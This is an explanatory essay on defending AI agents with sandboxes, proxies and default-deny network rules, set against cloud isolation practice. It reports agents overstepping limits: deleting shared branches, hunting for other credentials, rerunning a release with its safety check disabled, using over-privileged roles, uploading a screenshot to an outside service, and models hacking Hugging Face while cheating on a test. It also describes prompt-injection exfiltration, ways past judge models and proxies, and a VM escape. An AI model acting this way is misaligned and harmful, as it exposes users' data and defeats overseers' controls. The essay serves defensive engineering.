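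People may judge approval requests better when they get fewer of them. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Sophos recommends automatic approval for frequent, safe actions and a human decision for rare, irreversible ones. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends that software never remember an approval for an action outside the sandbox's limits, because an attacker could later exploit a permission the user gave for a good reason. Asking every time would bring back fatigue if the requests were frequent, so NVIDIA recommends a short allowlist for routine connections, which leaves only unusual ones for a person to review. The third premise does give some support to network rules here, because a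 rule that settles most cases in advance saves the user's attention for the rest.

### Premise 4: a boundary outside the model holds whatever the cause

A network rule allows or blocks a connection based on its destination, whether the cause is an injected instruction, an overeager shortcut or a user's mistake. NVIDIA says the rule should be enforced below the agent's own software, called the harness, because the harness can inspect a command before it starts but can't monitor a second program that the command launches. A rule in the operating system applies to every process in the sandbox, however it started.

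The clearest case is Anthropic's exercise with the emailed prompt, in which the attack worked in 24 of 25 runs (96%). On Gray Swan's benchmark, single injections from third-party content succeeded against Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 less than 1% of the time, and even an attacker Gray Swan had trained on its test scenarios succeeded in only 9.26% of its attempts against Fable 5.1. The tests differ in many ways, but much of the gap is probably because the request in Anthropic's exercise came from the user, so there was nothing for the model's defences to detect. Blocking the outgoing connection would have stopped the theft in every run without anyone having to judge whether the request was genuine.

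After the exercise, staff discussed the working prompt on Slack, the company's chat system. Someone then noticed that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack, which meant the thread could expose them to the same attack. The team added a distinctive marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

Anthropic concluded at the time that only the environment could have prevented the leak, but that is less clear now. By August, the company had defined a category of actions that auto mode's classifier should never approve, even at the user's request, including sending secrets outside. A user who wants to do so has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. A model can therefore enforce something like a network rule, but with less certainty. An earlier version of the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, many of them disguised. A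 working egress rule has no comparable miss rate for destinations not on its list.

NVIDIA's testers saw the difference from the attacker's side. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* covers six months of assessments, from simple coding tools to assistants that are always on. The exploitable agents typically had some of the same four faults:

- They answered people who should have had no access to them. Some agents held one employee's credentials and took requests from anyone on the internal network.
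- They had tools that could run any code.
- They had no limits on outgoing connections.
- They could read secrets, such as access tokens, in plain text.

The usual protection was an instruction telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model as judge. The testers reliably got past both. They posed as administrators fixing a fault, worked up to a harmful request in small steps, or hid the harmful part inside a routine job such as installing a package. One agent wrote and ran a program that gave the testers remote control of its environment.

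Where network access was denied by default, the testers had to work entirely through the agent, keeping it cooperative, getting past filters on its output and starting again when it began to refuse. This slowed them down and made their results less reliable, but it did not always stop them. They could often persuade an agent to print its credentials in the chat window, which no operator could close without making the agent useless. NVIDIA's rough ranking of controls puts denying outgoing traffic third, after restricting who may use the agent and running its commands in a sandbox. NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents it tested or how many attacks succeeded, so its account is good evidence of what skilled attackers exploit but not of how common each fault is.

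The chat window illustrates a general weakness of the boundary, which stops only the traffic it forbids. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own servers, so its allowlist included them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could make the agent upload the user's other files to those servers, using a key for the attacker's account. The filter checked the destination and let the files through. Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry grants every function available at that address. The established components of its sandboxes had held, but the filter its own engineers had written failed.

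### Harm through access the agent properly holds

As Sophos notes, a sandbox gives no protection against misuse of the tools and credentials an agent needs for its job. This is a deeper objection to the fourth premise, and better filters would not resolve it.

A mail assistant might have a network rule that permits two destinations, the model's provider and the company's mail service. Suppose a user asks it to send the new price list to Martin. The address book has two Martins, a customer and a former colleague who now works for a competitor, and the assistant picks the wrong one. It connects to the permitted mail service with a valid token, and the service delivers the price list to the competitor over its own connection, which the assistant's rule does not cover. No attacker was involved, and every control worked as designed. The assistant could also delete a year of correspondence without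 contacting any new address.

An attacker can use the same route, like the stranger whose enquiry ended with an instruction to copy out the latest contract. Anthropic notes that when injected text gets an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

Many of the recorded failures do not involve an outside address. Anthropic describes five cases, adapted from its incident log, that auto mode is meant to block. In one, an agent told to "clean up old branches" began deleting them from the shared repository. Another, told to "cancel my job", tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it might have been someone else's. A third got a login error and searched the machine for other credentials, and a fourth repeated a failed software release with the safety check turned off. Only the fifth tried to reach an outside address, by posting a script on a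 public GitHub page. A network filter might have allowed even that, because many coding agents need access to GitHub.

Auto mode stopped three more incidents inside Anthropic. One agent tried to publish a report on a public site after an internal upload failed. Another set out to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of containers and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs on hundreds of processors. The third, asked to set up read-only access to billing data, tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. A default-deny network could have stopped the first, but the other two involved internal or cloud systems where the agents had been assigned work. That makes two of the eight incidents that network rules could have stopped, which is not an estimate of how often such rules help, because Anthropic picked these examples to show what its classifier is for.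 But the other six are serious, and a closed network would have stopped few or none of them.

Supporters of default-deny can apply the rule to actions as well as destinations. Sophos proposes sealed tools, in which a separate process holds the credential and offers the agent a fixed set of operations. A mail tool, for example, could let the agent save drafts but not delete anything. This removes much of the risk, but Sophos concedes that a compromised agent can, without holding any secret, misuse the operations it is allowed to call. An agent allowed to send mail can send the wrong mail. Catching that error requires a reviewer that understands the message, either a person who may be tired or a model that will sometimes be wrong. These checks are still needed, despite the limits that premises 2 and 3 describe.

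How much network denial achieves therefore depends on the agent's work. Sophos uses the programmer Simon Willison's phrase "the lethal trifecta" for an agent that can see private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside. Data theft by injection needs all three. An agent that summarises contracts can do its job without outside communication, so closing its network removes most of the opportunity for theft. A mail assistant, however, has to communicate with the outside to do its job.

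The argument supports denying network access by default as one layer of defence, but does not show that it is enough on its own. The rule limits an agent to a list of permitted connections that someone can review and shorten, and it blocks all others, however persuasive the prompt behind them. But if a company restricts network access and still gives its mail assistant full rights to send and delete, the mailbox is as exposed as before.

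## How a default-deny network policy works

Engineers usually enforce such a rule with a sandbox and a proxy. The sandbox stops the agent's programs from connecting directly to the internet, and the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, makes the permitted connections for them. The developer's coding job, in which an agent fixes a failing test, upgrades a package and opens a pull request, needs several of these connections. The simplest is to a public registry, to download the new package.

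### One download, step by step

On an unprotected laptop, the package manager looks up the registry's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names. It then connects to that address, sets up encryption and requests the file, without any check that the destination is on a list of allowed addresses.

Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes a stricter arrangement, in which the container or virtual machine has no external network interface, only a local channel to a proxy on the host. Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, presents an open-source sandbox built this way on the Firecracker microVM. Its proxy handles the download as follows:

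1. The package manager reads a setting that tells it to use the proxy. It sends the proxy the registry's name and port number and does not look up the address itself.
2. The proxy finds the name on the allowlist, looks up the address on the host and checks that it is a public one.
3. A separate program, which the agent cannot reach, applies its own policy to the connection and signs a record of the decision.
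4. The proxy connects to the address it has just checked. It does not look up the name again, because the answer could have changed.
5. The package manager starts an encrypted session, whose first message contains the server's name in readable form. The proxy confirms that this name matches the one in step 1, then passes traffic in both directions.

If the name is not on the list, Ghosh's proxy holds the connection for up to two minutes while a person on the host machine approves or rejects it. Other products refuse immediately. When Claude Code's sandbox blocks a connection, the command's result names the blocked host, so the model can report the problem or look for a permitted source.

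The proxy also records its decisions. Docker's *Network policies* documentation (early 2026) shows a log that lists each destination, the rule that matched it, the time of the last attempt and the number of attempts. OpenAI (2026) exports its proxy's decisions together with the user's prompts and the agent's tool results, which helps its security staff work out why an agent tried to connect somewhere. For a permitted encrypted connection, an ordinary log shows the destination but not what the agent sent.

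Programs can ignore the setting in step 1. Common tools such as pip and git follow it, but Anthropic notes that some programs connect directly, including the standard web-request function in Node.js, a widely used JavaScript platform. Hostile code could do the same. The sandbox makes these direct connections fail. On Linux, Claude Code runs each sandboxed command in a private network with no link to the real one. On macOS, the operating system by default blocks sandboxed commands from connecting to anything except the proxy.

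Encryption limits what the proxy can check. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's built-in proxy relies on the name the program supplies and does not normally decrypt the traffic. Hostile code may therefore be able to use domain fronting, in which the visible name belongs to a permitted site but the encrypted request asks for a different one. The comparison in step 5 catches only mismatches between visible names, so it would miss this one. To catch it, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again, and the operator has to make programs in the sandbox trust the proxy's own certificate. Some programs accept only one particular certificate, so they stop working. Docker's early version let users exempt those programs' destinations, but the proxy could then no longer inspect the traffic sent there.

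### Routes that a list of websites can miss

A DNS lookup, which finds the address for a domain name, can carry data out even if the program never connects to the site. The lookup passes through other servers to one run by the domain's owner, who can read whatever the program put in the name. An agent at OpenAI reached an outside chatbot this way. Ghosh's virtual machine therefore makes no lookups of its own, and the proxy does not look up an unlisted name until someone has approved it. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes another solution, an internal lookup service that applies the same policy as the proxy.

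Private addresses are a second gap. Companies use these addresses, such as those starting with 10 or 192.168, for internal databases and administration pages, some of which have no password because only colleagues are supposed to reach them. A public name can point to a private address, so the proxy has to check the address as well as the name. Before version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to whatever address a permitted name led to. It now refuses names that lead only to the user's own machine or to a few special local ranges, but still connects to a permitted name on the company's internal network. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's proxy by default blocks any name that leads to a private address, even if the name is on the list. OpenAI concedes that an attacker who controls a name could still change its address between the check and the connection. Ghosh's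 proxy avoids this by connecting to the address it checked.

Programs on a rented cloud machine can query 169.254.169.254, the metadata address, for information about the machine, and the reply can include temporary credentials for the owner's cloud account. An agent that reached this address could obtain access that nobody meant to give it. Ghosh's proxy blocks the address and its equivalents at several cloud providers, even if the allowlist includes them.

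Programs also use non-web protocols. Claude Code's sandbox blocks traffic such as video-call protocols and the ping command, and most database drivers fail even when their destination is allowed, because they don't use the proxy. Anthropic's remedy is to run such tools outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. Docker's newer design avoids some of these failures by sending every ordinary (TCP) connection through its proxy, whether or not it carries web traffic. It turns off UDP, the main alternative to TCP, unless the user enables an experimental feature.

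### Credentials the agent can use but not read

To open the pull request, the agent has to prove to the code host that it is acting for the developer. If her access token is in the sandbox, any package's installation script can copy it. Credential injection keeps the token outside the sandbox and gives the agent a placeholder, like IronCurtain's fake API key. In the version Docker's *Architecture* describes, the proxy swaps in the real token only after checking that the policy permits the destination.

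The proxy must limit where it makes this substitution, because hostile code could otherwise send the placeholder to a permitted site where an attacker can read incoming messages, and the proxy would fill in the real token. Ghosh ties each secret to exact hosts and to one header, the part of a request that normally carries credentials. In traffic that it can read, the proxy blocks the placeholder everywhere else and removes the real value from replies, in case a server repeats it. Claude Code users can also list the hosts that may receive a credential. Without that list, the proxy supplies the credential to every host on the network allowlist, so each new entry exposes the credential to one more service.

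Substitution works only on traffic the proxy can read, which in Claude Code requires turning on an experimental decryption setting. Without it, the placeholder goes to the server unchanged and the login fails, but the secret stays safe. A more serious mistake is to store a secret in a well-protected vault and then copy it into the agent's environment. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* points out that code the agent writes can then read it. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex avoids this by making configured secrets available only while it prepares the environment and deleting them before the agent starts.

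Credential injection prevents the theft of a credential but not its misuse. For example, Docker's sandboxes by default let programs inside them use the SSH keys a developer uses to log in to other machines. The private keys stay on the host, but any program in the sandbox can request signatures made with them. This access ends when the operator closes the sandbox, whereas a stolen key works until someone revokes it.

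### A policy for the coding job

A strict policy for the developer's job could have three entries and refuse everything else.

| Destination | Purpose | What the agent can still do there |
|---|---|---|
| Model service | Send prompts and receive replies | Send any file it can read, and use any other function at that address, such as file storage |
| Company package mirror | Download the upgraded package | Install a package that contains hostile code, and put small amounts of data in its requests |
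| Code host | Fetch the project and open the pull request | Read text written by strangers, and publish whatever its token allows |

The sandbox's list of allowed domains may not need to include the model service. Claude Code and Codex confine the commands the agent runs, while the harness contacts the model from outside the sandbox. Docker puts the whole agent in the virtual machine, so under its strictest preset the agent cannot reach its model until the user adds the model service to the list. Keeping the harness outside makes that entry unnecessary, but it also means the sandbox does not control some tools. In Claude Code, the list of domains for sandboxed commands does not apply to the built-in tool that fetches web pages, which follows separate permission rules.

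The mirror is a server that holds copies of packages. If it is on the company's internal network, the operator has to exempt it from the block on private address ranges. Ghosh warns that the public proxy for packages in the Go programming language fetches material from other sites at its caller's request, so it could pass data from the workspace to those sites. A mirror that serves only packages the company has already copied would not have this problem. The operator could also remove the mirror from the allowlist once installation ends.

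OpenAI's *Agent internet access* offers another restriction, which limits its cloud agents to web methods meant for retrieving information. This blocks ordinary uploads, but a request to retrieve a page can still carry data in the address. InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out*, a hands-on guide of 1 November 2026, cites a bug report in which a model requested 11 invented web addresses, one of which sent a harmless fragment of the page it was working on off the machine. The restriction would work for the mirror but not for the model service or the code host, because prompts and code changes are uploads.

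The code host is the hardest allowlist entry to narrow. Anthropic and Docker both warn that allowing all of github.com creates a way to send data out, because anyone can open an account and post content there. A token limited to one repository reduces what the agent can do in the developer's name, but it doesn't restrict requests that carry somebody else's token. A pull request can also do damage, because projects often contain files that specify which programs the code host runs when a change arrives, and those programs may have credentials and network access that the agent never had.

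The operator can avoid this entry by letting something outside the sandbox handle the code. Anthropic suggests a tool that accepts version-control commands from the agent and passes them to a proxy on the host, which adds the credential. Ghosh's sandbox returns the agent's work as a list of changes, and the host accepts or rejects each file before writing any. It rejects edits to automation files unless the user explicitly allows them. The developer can then review the result and upload it herself. This takes her some time, but the agent has no connection to the code host.

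### A permitted address includes all its functions

An attack on Claude Cowork shows why even a short list of allowed addresses needs close scrutiny. A malicious file made the agent upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account through the address of Anthropic's own API, which Cowork cannot work without. Willison (2026) drew attention to the attack on 14 January in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, crediting PromptArmor with the discovery.

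The proxy checked where the data was going but not whose account would receive it. All of Anthropic's customers use the same address, which offers file storage as well as replies from the model. Removing other entries from the allowlist would have made no difference. Credential injection alone would not have helped either, because the attacker supplied a working key and did not need to steal the user's.

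Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy that reads the traffic to its API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the token issued to that virtual machine for the session, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another site, which might have been a way around the allowlist. The engineers put this proxy inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program. However, code able to take over the virtual machine's operating system could presumably tamper with the proxy, but it could not tamper with one on the host.

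The repair works well for a model service, because only one account has any legitimate use there, but less well for a code host. A similar proxy could reject every token except the developer's, but an agent using her token could still post a private file on a public page. To prevent that, the operator would have to decrypt the traffic, write rules about which functions the agent may use, and revise them whenever the service adds a function. Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant". On that view, an operator deciding whether to add a well-known company's domain should give more weight to what a stranger with an account there could receive than to the company's good reputation.

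Ready-made lists often fail this test. Docker acknowledges that its default entries include broad patterns such as *.googleapis.com, which covers many Google services besides AI. According to Docker's *Local policy*, its middle preset has also permitted every address under Microsoft's Azure Blob Storage since version 0.35.0. Each Azure customer stores files under a separate address, and an attacker can become a customer. The "common dependencies" list for Codex in the cloud has 71 domains, including google.com, azure.com and github.com. These presets still block most of the internet, so they stop an attacker who relies on a private server, but they do much less against one who rents space from a large cloud company.

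### Which products deny by default

The main coding products have different defaults, and a company that installs one without changing its settings may get no network denial at all.

| Product | Denial on at installation? | What happens at an unlisted destination |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on a user's machine, current documentation | Yes | Codex asks for approval before running a command that needs the network |
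| Codex in the cloud, current documentation | Yes, once setup ends | The connection fails |
| Docker Sandboxes, current documentation | The user chooses on first use, and the preselected option denies | The proxy refuses the connection |
| Claude Code, autumn 2026 | No, the sandbox is off | With the sandbox on, the user or a classifier decides, unless a strict setting refuses |

Codex is therefore the only one of these products that denies network access by default. But a user who turns on network access for commands gets an unrestricted connection unless they also enable a separate proxy feature to limit it to listed destinations. In May 2026, OpenAI described a managed policy for its own staff's agents that allows expected destinations, blocks some by name and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

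Docker changed its default during 2026. In the early experimental version, the policy blocked only private and local addresses, so a new sandbox could reach the whole public internet. By spring, Docker's *Default security posture* described a rule that blocked all web traffic unless the user had permitted it. Users now choose between Open, Balanced and Locked Down before running their first sandbox. Balanced, the preselected option, denies by default but permits a list of common development services. Docker keeps a separate policy for sandboxes that run in its cloud, so rules that a developer has added on her laptop do not apply there. Even the cloud's "deny-all" setting allows traffic to destinations permitted by agent-specific rules.

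When someone turns on Claude Code's sandbox, its list of allowed domains is strict because it starts empty. Until the sandbox is on, permission requests or the auto mode classifier control what commands do, and Anthropic's tests found weaknesses in both. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can submit it for approval to run outside, and an earlier rule permitting that command approves the second run without a prompt. Administrators can disable these retries and lock the list of domains.

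The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* recommends that staff start with Balanced and widen access project by project, using a small file stored with the project's code so that a colleague reviews each new domain like a code change. Without such a file, according to the guidance, permissions pile up on one engineer's machine where nobody else can see them. The university marks this guidance as provisional and warns that an agent can still misuse a permitted service. Balanced is also more permissive than the three-entry policy, so a team with sensitive data might prefer to start with Locked Down and add the few destinations its job needs.

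### Testing that denial works

Users soon complain when a rule blocks too much, as Saltzer and Schroeder observed, but they have no reason to complain when it blocks nothing. InsiderLLM's guide describes an example from tests of ways to cut off an agent's network access on Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. Systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux machines, has a setting to deny all network addresses. When an ordinary user applied the setting to their own services, systemd accepted it but let all the traffic through.

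The fault had been public for almost four years. In December 2022, Farblos reported the same result to the systemd mailing list in *Using IPAddressAllow/IPAddressDeny on --user scopes*. The setting blocked all three test packets when applied with administrator rights and none when applied without them. Poettering (2022), one of systemd's developers, replied that the Linux kernel reserves the filtering mechanism for privileged processes. A person reading the configuration would have seen a correct rule and had no reason to suspect that it wasn't enforced.

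The test therefore has to attempt real connections from where the agent's commands run. Anthropic warns that a command the user types at Claude Code's own shell prompt usually runs outside the sandbox, so the user should ask the agent to run it and decline any offer to retry it outside the sandbox. OpenAI provides a command that runs any program under Codex's sandbox. Docker has one that reports whether the current policy permits a given destination, which is a quick way to find a mistake in the rules but would not reveal a proxy that failed to apply them.

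At least one of the attempted connections should succeed, because if they all fail, the cause may be a broken network rather than the rule. The attempts expected to fail should include an unlisted website, a numerical address, a lookup of an unlisted name, a private address and, on a cloud machine, the metadata address. Ghosh's project runs 13 checks of this kind on real virtual machines, including one to confirm that the proxy supplies a secret to the right host and blocks it in the wrong header. The checks take 28.5 seconds in total, so an operator could repeat something similar after every software update. Tests with malformed input also found nine faults in the project's proxy and related components, all since fixed.

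Operators should also test what happens when part of the protection is missing. If Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, for instance because a Linux machine lacks a required package, Claude Code runs commands without it by default, and an administrator has to change a setting to make it exit instead. Ghosh's system, by contrast, will not normally start without the program that decides which connections to allow. If that program stops responding during a job, the proxy blocks every new connection until the program responds again.

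## What cloud providers do with strangers' virtual machines

Cloud companies rent computers to anyone with a payment method, so they run programs from people they know almost nothing about. People who want strict rules for agents often cite this experience. Zenla and Huang, in *The Untrusted Tenant*, urge companies to treat every agent as an untrusted tenant and to reuse methods cloud providers have refined over decades. Zenla is chief technology officer of Edera, a vendor in this field. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, also recommends copying shared platforms, whose designers assume that each customer's workload is hostile.

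People who think the rules go too far can also cite cloud providers, which have commonly let a new customer's machine contact the whole internet. Providers are strict about isolation but much looser about network access, so the two precedents have to be judged separately.

### How Amazon isolates its customers' programs

Amazon built the Firecracker microVM for Lambda, a service that runs customers' programs on servers Amazon manages. According to Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020), Lambda's engineers first chose ordinary virtual machines over containers for their stronger isolation, then developed Firecracker to get similar protection with overhead closer to a container's. By 2020, Lambda was handling trillions of requests a month for hundreds of thousands of customers and ran each customer program in a separate microVM.

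Firecracker's design document treats guest code as malicious from the moment it starts, so nobody at Amazon has to decide whether a particular customer is honest. Outside researchers make the same assumption. *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM*, by Weissman, Eisenbarth and colleagues, considers a malicious user who runs arbitrary code in one microVM to steal or alter another user's data.

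Such a user would have to get through several layers:

1. The attacker's program makes its system calls to the microVM's own kernel. Taking over that kernel gives the attacker control of one microVM, which holds only the attacker's own code and data.
2. To reach the host, the attacker needs a flaw in something that the microVM shares with it. One candidate is KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Another is Firecracker itself, a program on the host that imitates a disk, a network card and a few other devices.
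3. A flaw in Firecracker's device code might give the attacker control of the Firecracker process. But a filter limits the system calls this process can make, and a companion program, the jailer, removes its administrator rights and hides most of the host's files from it.
4. The attacker then needs a further flaw in the host's kernel, and it has to be one that the permitted system calls can reach.

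Amazon also reduced the amount of code exposed in the second step. Firecracker has 50,000 lines of code, according to Amazon Science, compared with more than 1.4 million in QEMU, a general-purpose program for running virtual machines. Much of the difference comes from not imitating devices that programs on Lambda don't need, such as USB ports, displays, speakers and microphones.

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) measured how much of the host's kernel different engines use. They ran the same Python job 100 times in each of five sandbox products and counted the distinct system calls that reached the host. They also counted the security flaws in each engine that its developers or outside researchers published between May 2024 and May 2026. The table gives their results for Firecracker, gVisor and runc, the program that starts most ordinary containers.

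| Engine | Different system calls used | System calls its filter allows | Published flaws | Flaws that might let code reach the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | 13 | 55 | 2 | 2 |
| gVisor | 41 | 84 | 3 | 0 |
| runc | 62 | No filter in the product tested | 4 | 4 |

Linux has more than 400 system calls, and Firecracker and gVisor both block access to most of the kernel. This reduces exposure to kernel flaws, about 3,500 of which became public in a two-year period. A program in an ordinary container can try to exploit any flaw that an unprivileged user can trigger. In a microVM, the same program would mostly be attacking its own guest kernel.

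The flaw counts are too small to rank the engines, and they also depend on how hard people have looked. A fourth engine, libkrun, had no published flaws, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov did not count this in its favour because they found no public programme testing it with malformed input and no academic study of it.

Other providers offer similar protection. Podala Narasimha's examples for Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, use gVisor on Google's managed service and lightweight virtual machines on Microsoft's. But installing one of these engines doesn't reproduce everything a provider does. Firecracker's documentation warns that safely sharing a machine between customers also depends on a well-configured Linux host.

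### What the isolation costs a provider

*Firecracker* (2020), a paper by the system's engineers, Agache, Brooker and colleagues, rejects the traditional choice between secure virtual machines with high overhead and containers with less overhead but weaker security. A summary of the paper, also titled *Firecracker* (2020), reports start-up times of about 100 to 150 milliseconds. Each Firecracker microVM added about 3 MB of memory, compared with 13 MB for Cloud Hypervisor, another microVM engine, and 131 MB for QEMU.

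For a program that needs 128 MB of memory, Firecracker adds a little over 2%, while QEMU roughly doubles the total. On a server with 1,000 such programs, the difference is about 128 GB. These figures exclude the memory that each guest's kernel uses. In 2020, Firecracker handled disk requests one at a time, so programs got much less speed than the disks could deliver.

Wang and Zheng give a similar figure for 2026, about 100 milliseconds, and Zenla and Huang describe microVMs as starting in "hundreds of milliseconds". They conclude that the old objection to the overhead of strong isolation no longer holds. That is reasonable for a provider's memory and processor time, since Amazon can start up to 150 microVMs a second on one server and run thousands at once. The figures are less relevant to an organisation with a dozen agents, whose larger expense may be the staff who set up and maintain the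 system.

### What a new virtual machine can contact

Amazon's rented virtual machines have long had internet access by default. A machine launched in an account's default network gets a public address, and the default rules allow all outbound traffic.

In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026), two gVisor developers demonstrate the ordinary procedure for setting up a virtual machine on Google's cloud. They created the machine with a command that contained no network settings, then downloaded system updates, a graphics driver and Docker from the internet without having to grant outbound access first. This was one project, and a company can set stricter rules for its own.

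Microsoft used to do much the same. If a customer on its Azure cloud didn't set up an outbound connection, Azure supplied one through a hidden public address that Microsoft owned. Microsoft changed this in 2026. *Private subnets by default in Azure Virtual Networks* (aimeelittleton, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Azure networking blog, explains that virtual machines in newly created networks now have no public outbound connection unless the customer configures one. *Networking Foundation* (Helm, 2026), an analyst's guide to Microsoft's plans, likewise describes new Azure networks as disconnected from the internet by default since March.

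Microsoft's decision to make customers ask for an internet connection is the best cloud precedent for denying network access by default, because a large provider judged that its customers could cope with the requirement. However, only one of Microsoft's three stated reasons was security. An internet connection that nobody requested conflicts with "zero trust", the principle that a network should not trust any machine or user automatically. The other two reasons were practical, as the hidden addresses used for these connections could change without warning, and machines in the same group could appear to the outside world under different addresses.

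The change also has wide exceptions. Existing networks keep their connections, including for new machines that customers add to them. In April the new default did not yet apply to networks created with Terraform, a popular tool for setting up cloud systems from configuration files. Customers who aren't ready can clear a checkbox to restore the old behaviour.

More importantly, Microsoft's default doesn't limit where a machine can connect once the customer adds an outbound route. A new Windows machine can't activate its licence or download updates without a connection, so Microsoft tells customers to add a route and recommends a NAT gateway, which sends many machines' traffic through a shared public address. A customer who adds the gateway has deliberately chosen to allow outbound access. The gateway blocks connections that start from the internet, but an agent on one of those machines could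 still send a file to any public server. To prevent that, the customer would also have to add a firewall or a proxy with an allowlist of destinations.

Podala Narasimha notes that the managed Kubernetes services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly offer rules that permit traffic by hostname, but the customer has to turn them on and list the permitted hostnames.

### How providers deal with misuse

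With the connection open, a provider has to control misuse in other ways. It has a contract with each customer, payment details and a record of what the customer's machines used. It can look for signs of abuse and switch a machine off or close the account. *Secret Design Docs*, an engineer's plan for a system that would run third parties' code, includes both kinds of control in its basic requirements. The system must isolate every process from the others, and its operators must be able to stop abusive actions immediately.

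Google Cloud's premium security service includes a scanner that checks the memory of customers' virtual machines for known kinds of malicious software, such as rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, and programs that mine cryptocurrency. The scanner is part of the hypervisor, outside the machine it examines, so it doesn't rely on the software inside to report accurately.

Engineers working on agents want to copy this arrangement. Superuser, the magazine of an open-source infrastructure community, reported on an April 2026 panel at which NVIDIA's Zvonko Kaiser asked whether anyone could trust an agent to report its own actions truthfully. Janet Kuo of Google answered that logging should be completely separate from the agent. An operator can do this fairly easily, for example by recording connections at the proxy.

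Abuse is harder to recognise in those records. Cryptocurrency mining looks much the same whoever does it, and few customers have a good reason to run a rootkit. But when an email assistant sends a price list to the wrong person, the record looks like ordinary work.

Detection and account closure come too late to stop the first harmful connection. Providers can accept this partly because a tenant is a person or company that can lose an account, pay damages or go to prison. Most tenants have something to lose, though some aren't deterred and some sign up with stolen cards.

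An agent can't be sued or fined. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that a human would have committed a serious crime by doing this. An operator can shut an agent down, but there is little reason to expect the threat of shutdown to deter the agent as prosecution deters a person.

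The company running an agent can still be held responsible, though. If its agent attacks a stranger from a rented virtual machine, the cloud provider can close the company's account, and the stranger can sue the company. For the provider, this arrangement works as before. It gives the company a reason to control its agent, but it doesn't give the company similar leverage over the agent.

### Which part of the practice applies to agents

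Cloud practice supports the assumption that an agent's code may attack its host. Xu Wang founded Kata Containers, a project that runs containers inside lightweight virtual machines. At the same April panel, he compared agents to untrusted programs in a public cloud. He would isolate the code that a model writes from the infrastructure because nobody can vouch for it. Amazon's experience suggests that this is practical on a very large scale.

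The method may be excessive for some agents. Kuo thought that ordinary containers might be enough for an agent that only summarises text, but that those running generated code or shell commands need stricter isolation. Kaiser disagreed about the summariser because hostile text could still redirect it. The damage a redirected agent could do depends on its tools, so Kuo's distinction is sensible if the operator uses controls outside the model to limit them.

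Cloud providers' handling of network traffic is a weaker precedent for agents, because a provider has no reason to stop tenants from sending out their own data. The files in an agent's virtual machine belong to the company that runs the agent, so when that company decides what outbound traffic to allow, it is more like a tenant than a provider such as Amazon. A more useful precedent is what a careful tenant does with a machine that holds the tenant's secrets. NIST's 2009 firewall guidance already advised organisations to block outbound traffic they don't need.

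This difference came up on the panel when an audience member asked how to give a sandboxed agent access to private data. Kaiser recommended confidential computing, which encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the owner of the hardware can't read it. That protects the data from the cloud provider and other tenants, but not from the agent, which has to read the data to do its job and could send it elsewhere if the network allowed.

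In a demonstration, Perot and Chen asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to open the gVisor website and take a screenshot. The agent's web interface couldn't display the picture, so the agent uploaded it to a temporary image-hosting service and replied with a link. Nobody had told it to use an outside service. The agent and its browser were running inside gVisor, and their isolation did not fail. The upload was harmless because the picture showed a public web page, but an agent could have done the same with a screenshot of an internal sales report.

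The people who recommend the tenant model for agents also recommend denying network access by default. Zenla and Huang recommend a list of permitted destinations for each agent because they think most agents need only a handful. Podala Narasimha treats isolation and network policy as separate layers. In his design, an agent can reach the internal name service, a gateway that checks its requests and one model service, while the sandboxes that run its generated code usually have no outside connection. He reports no measurements of how many attacks this would stop or how much work it would obstruct.

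This addition may well be right, but it needs its own justification. Anthropic's exercise with the emailed prompt, in which an agent sent its user's cloud credentials to an outside address, supports it better than anything Amazon does with Lambda.

### Whether a virtual machine still contains a capable agent

Cloud practice is a useful precedent only if virtual machines continue to contain the code they run. In the August 2026 Trail of Bits result, a model with advanced hacking skills broke out of an ordinary desktop virtual machine. Schneier (2026) wrote "It won't work" when introducing this result in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*.

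According to the passage Schneier quotes, an "off-the-shelf VM" isn't enough to contain a modern agent with hacking skills, because the VM has too much code open to attack. Even running it with a display exposes more code.

A hardened cloud microVM imitates less hardware than a desktop virtual machine, which imitates much of a personal computer so that it can run almost any operating system and let a person use it. *What Is a Firecracker microVM?*, a guide from the hosting company Fly.io, contrasts this full set of imitated hardware with the minimal one in Firecracker. Firecracker has no display code for an attacker to exploit, so the result for a desktop machine doesn't carry over directly to a service such as Lambda.

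*Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM* stresses that Firecracker relies heavily on KVM, the Linux component that also runs many ordinary virtual machines. A serious flaw in KVM could affect both kinds of machine. Removing devices doesn't help against such a flaw, or against attacks on the processor that the machines share.

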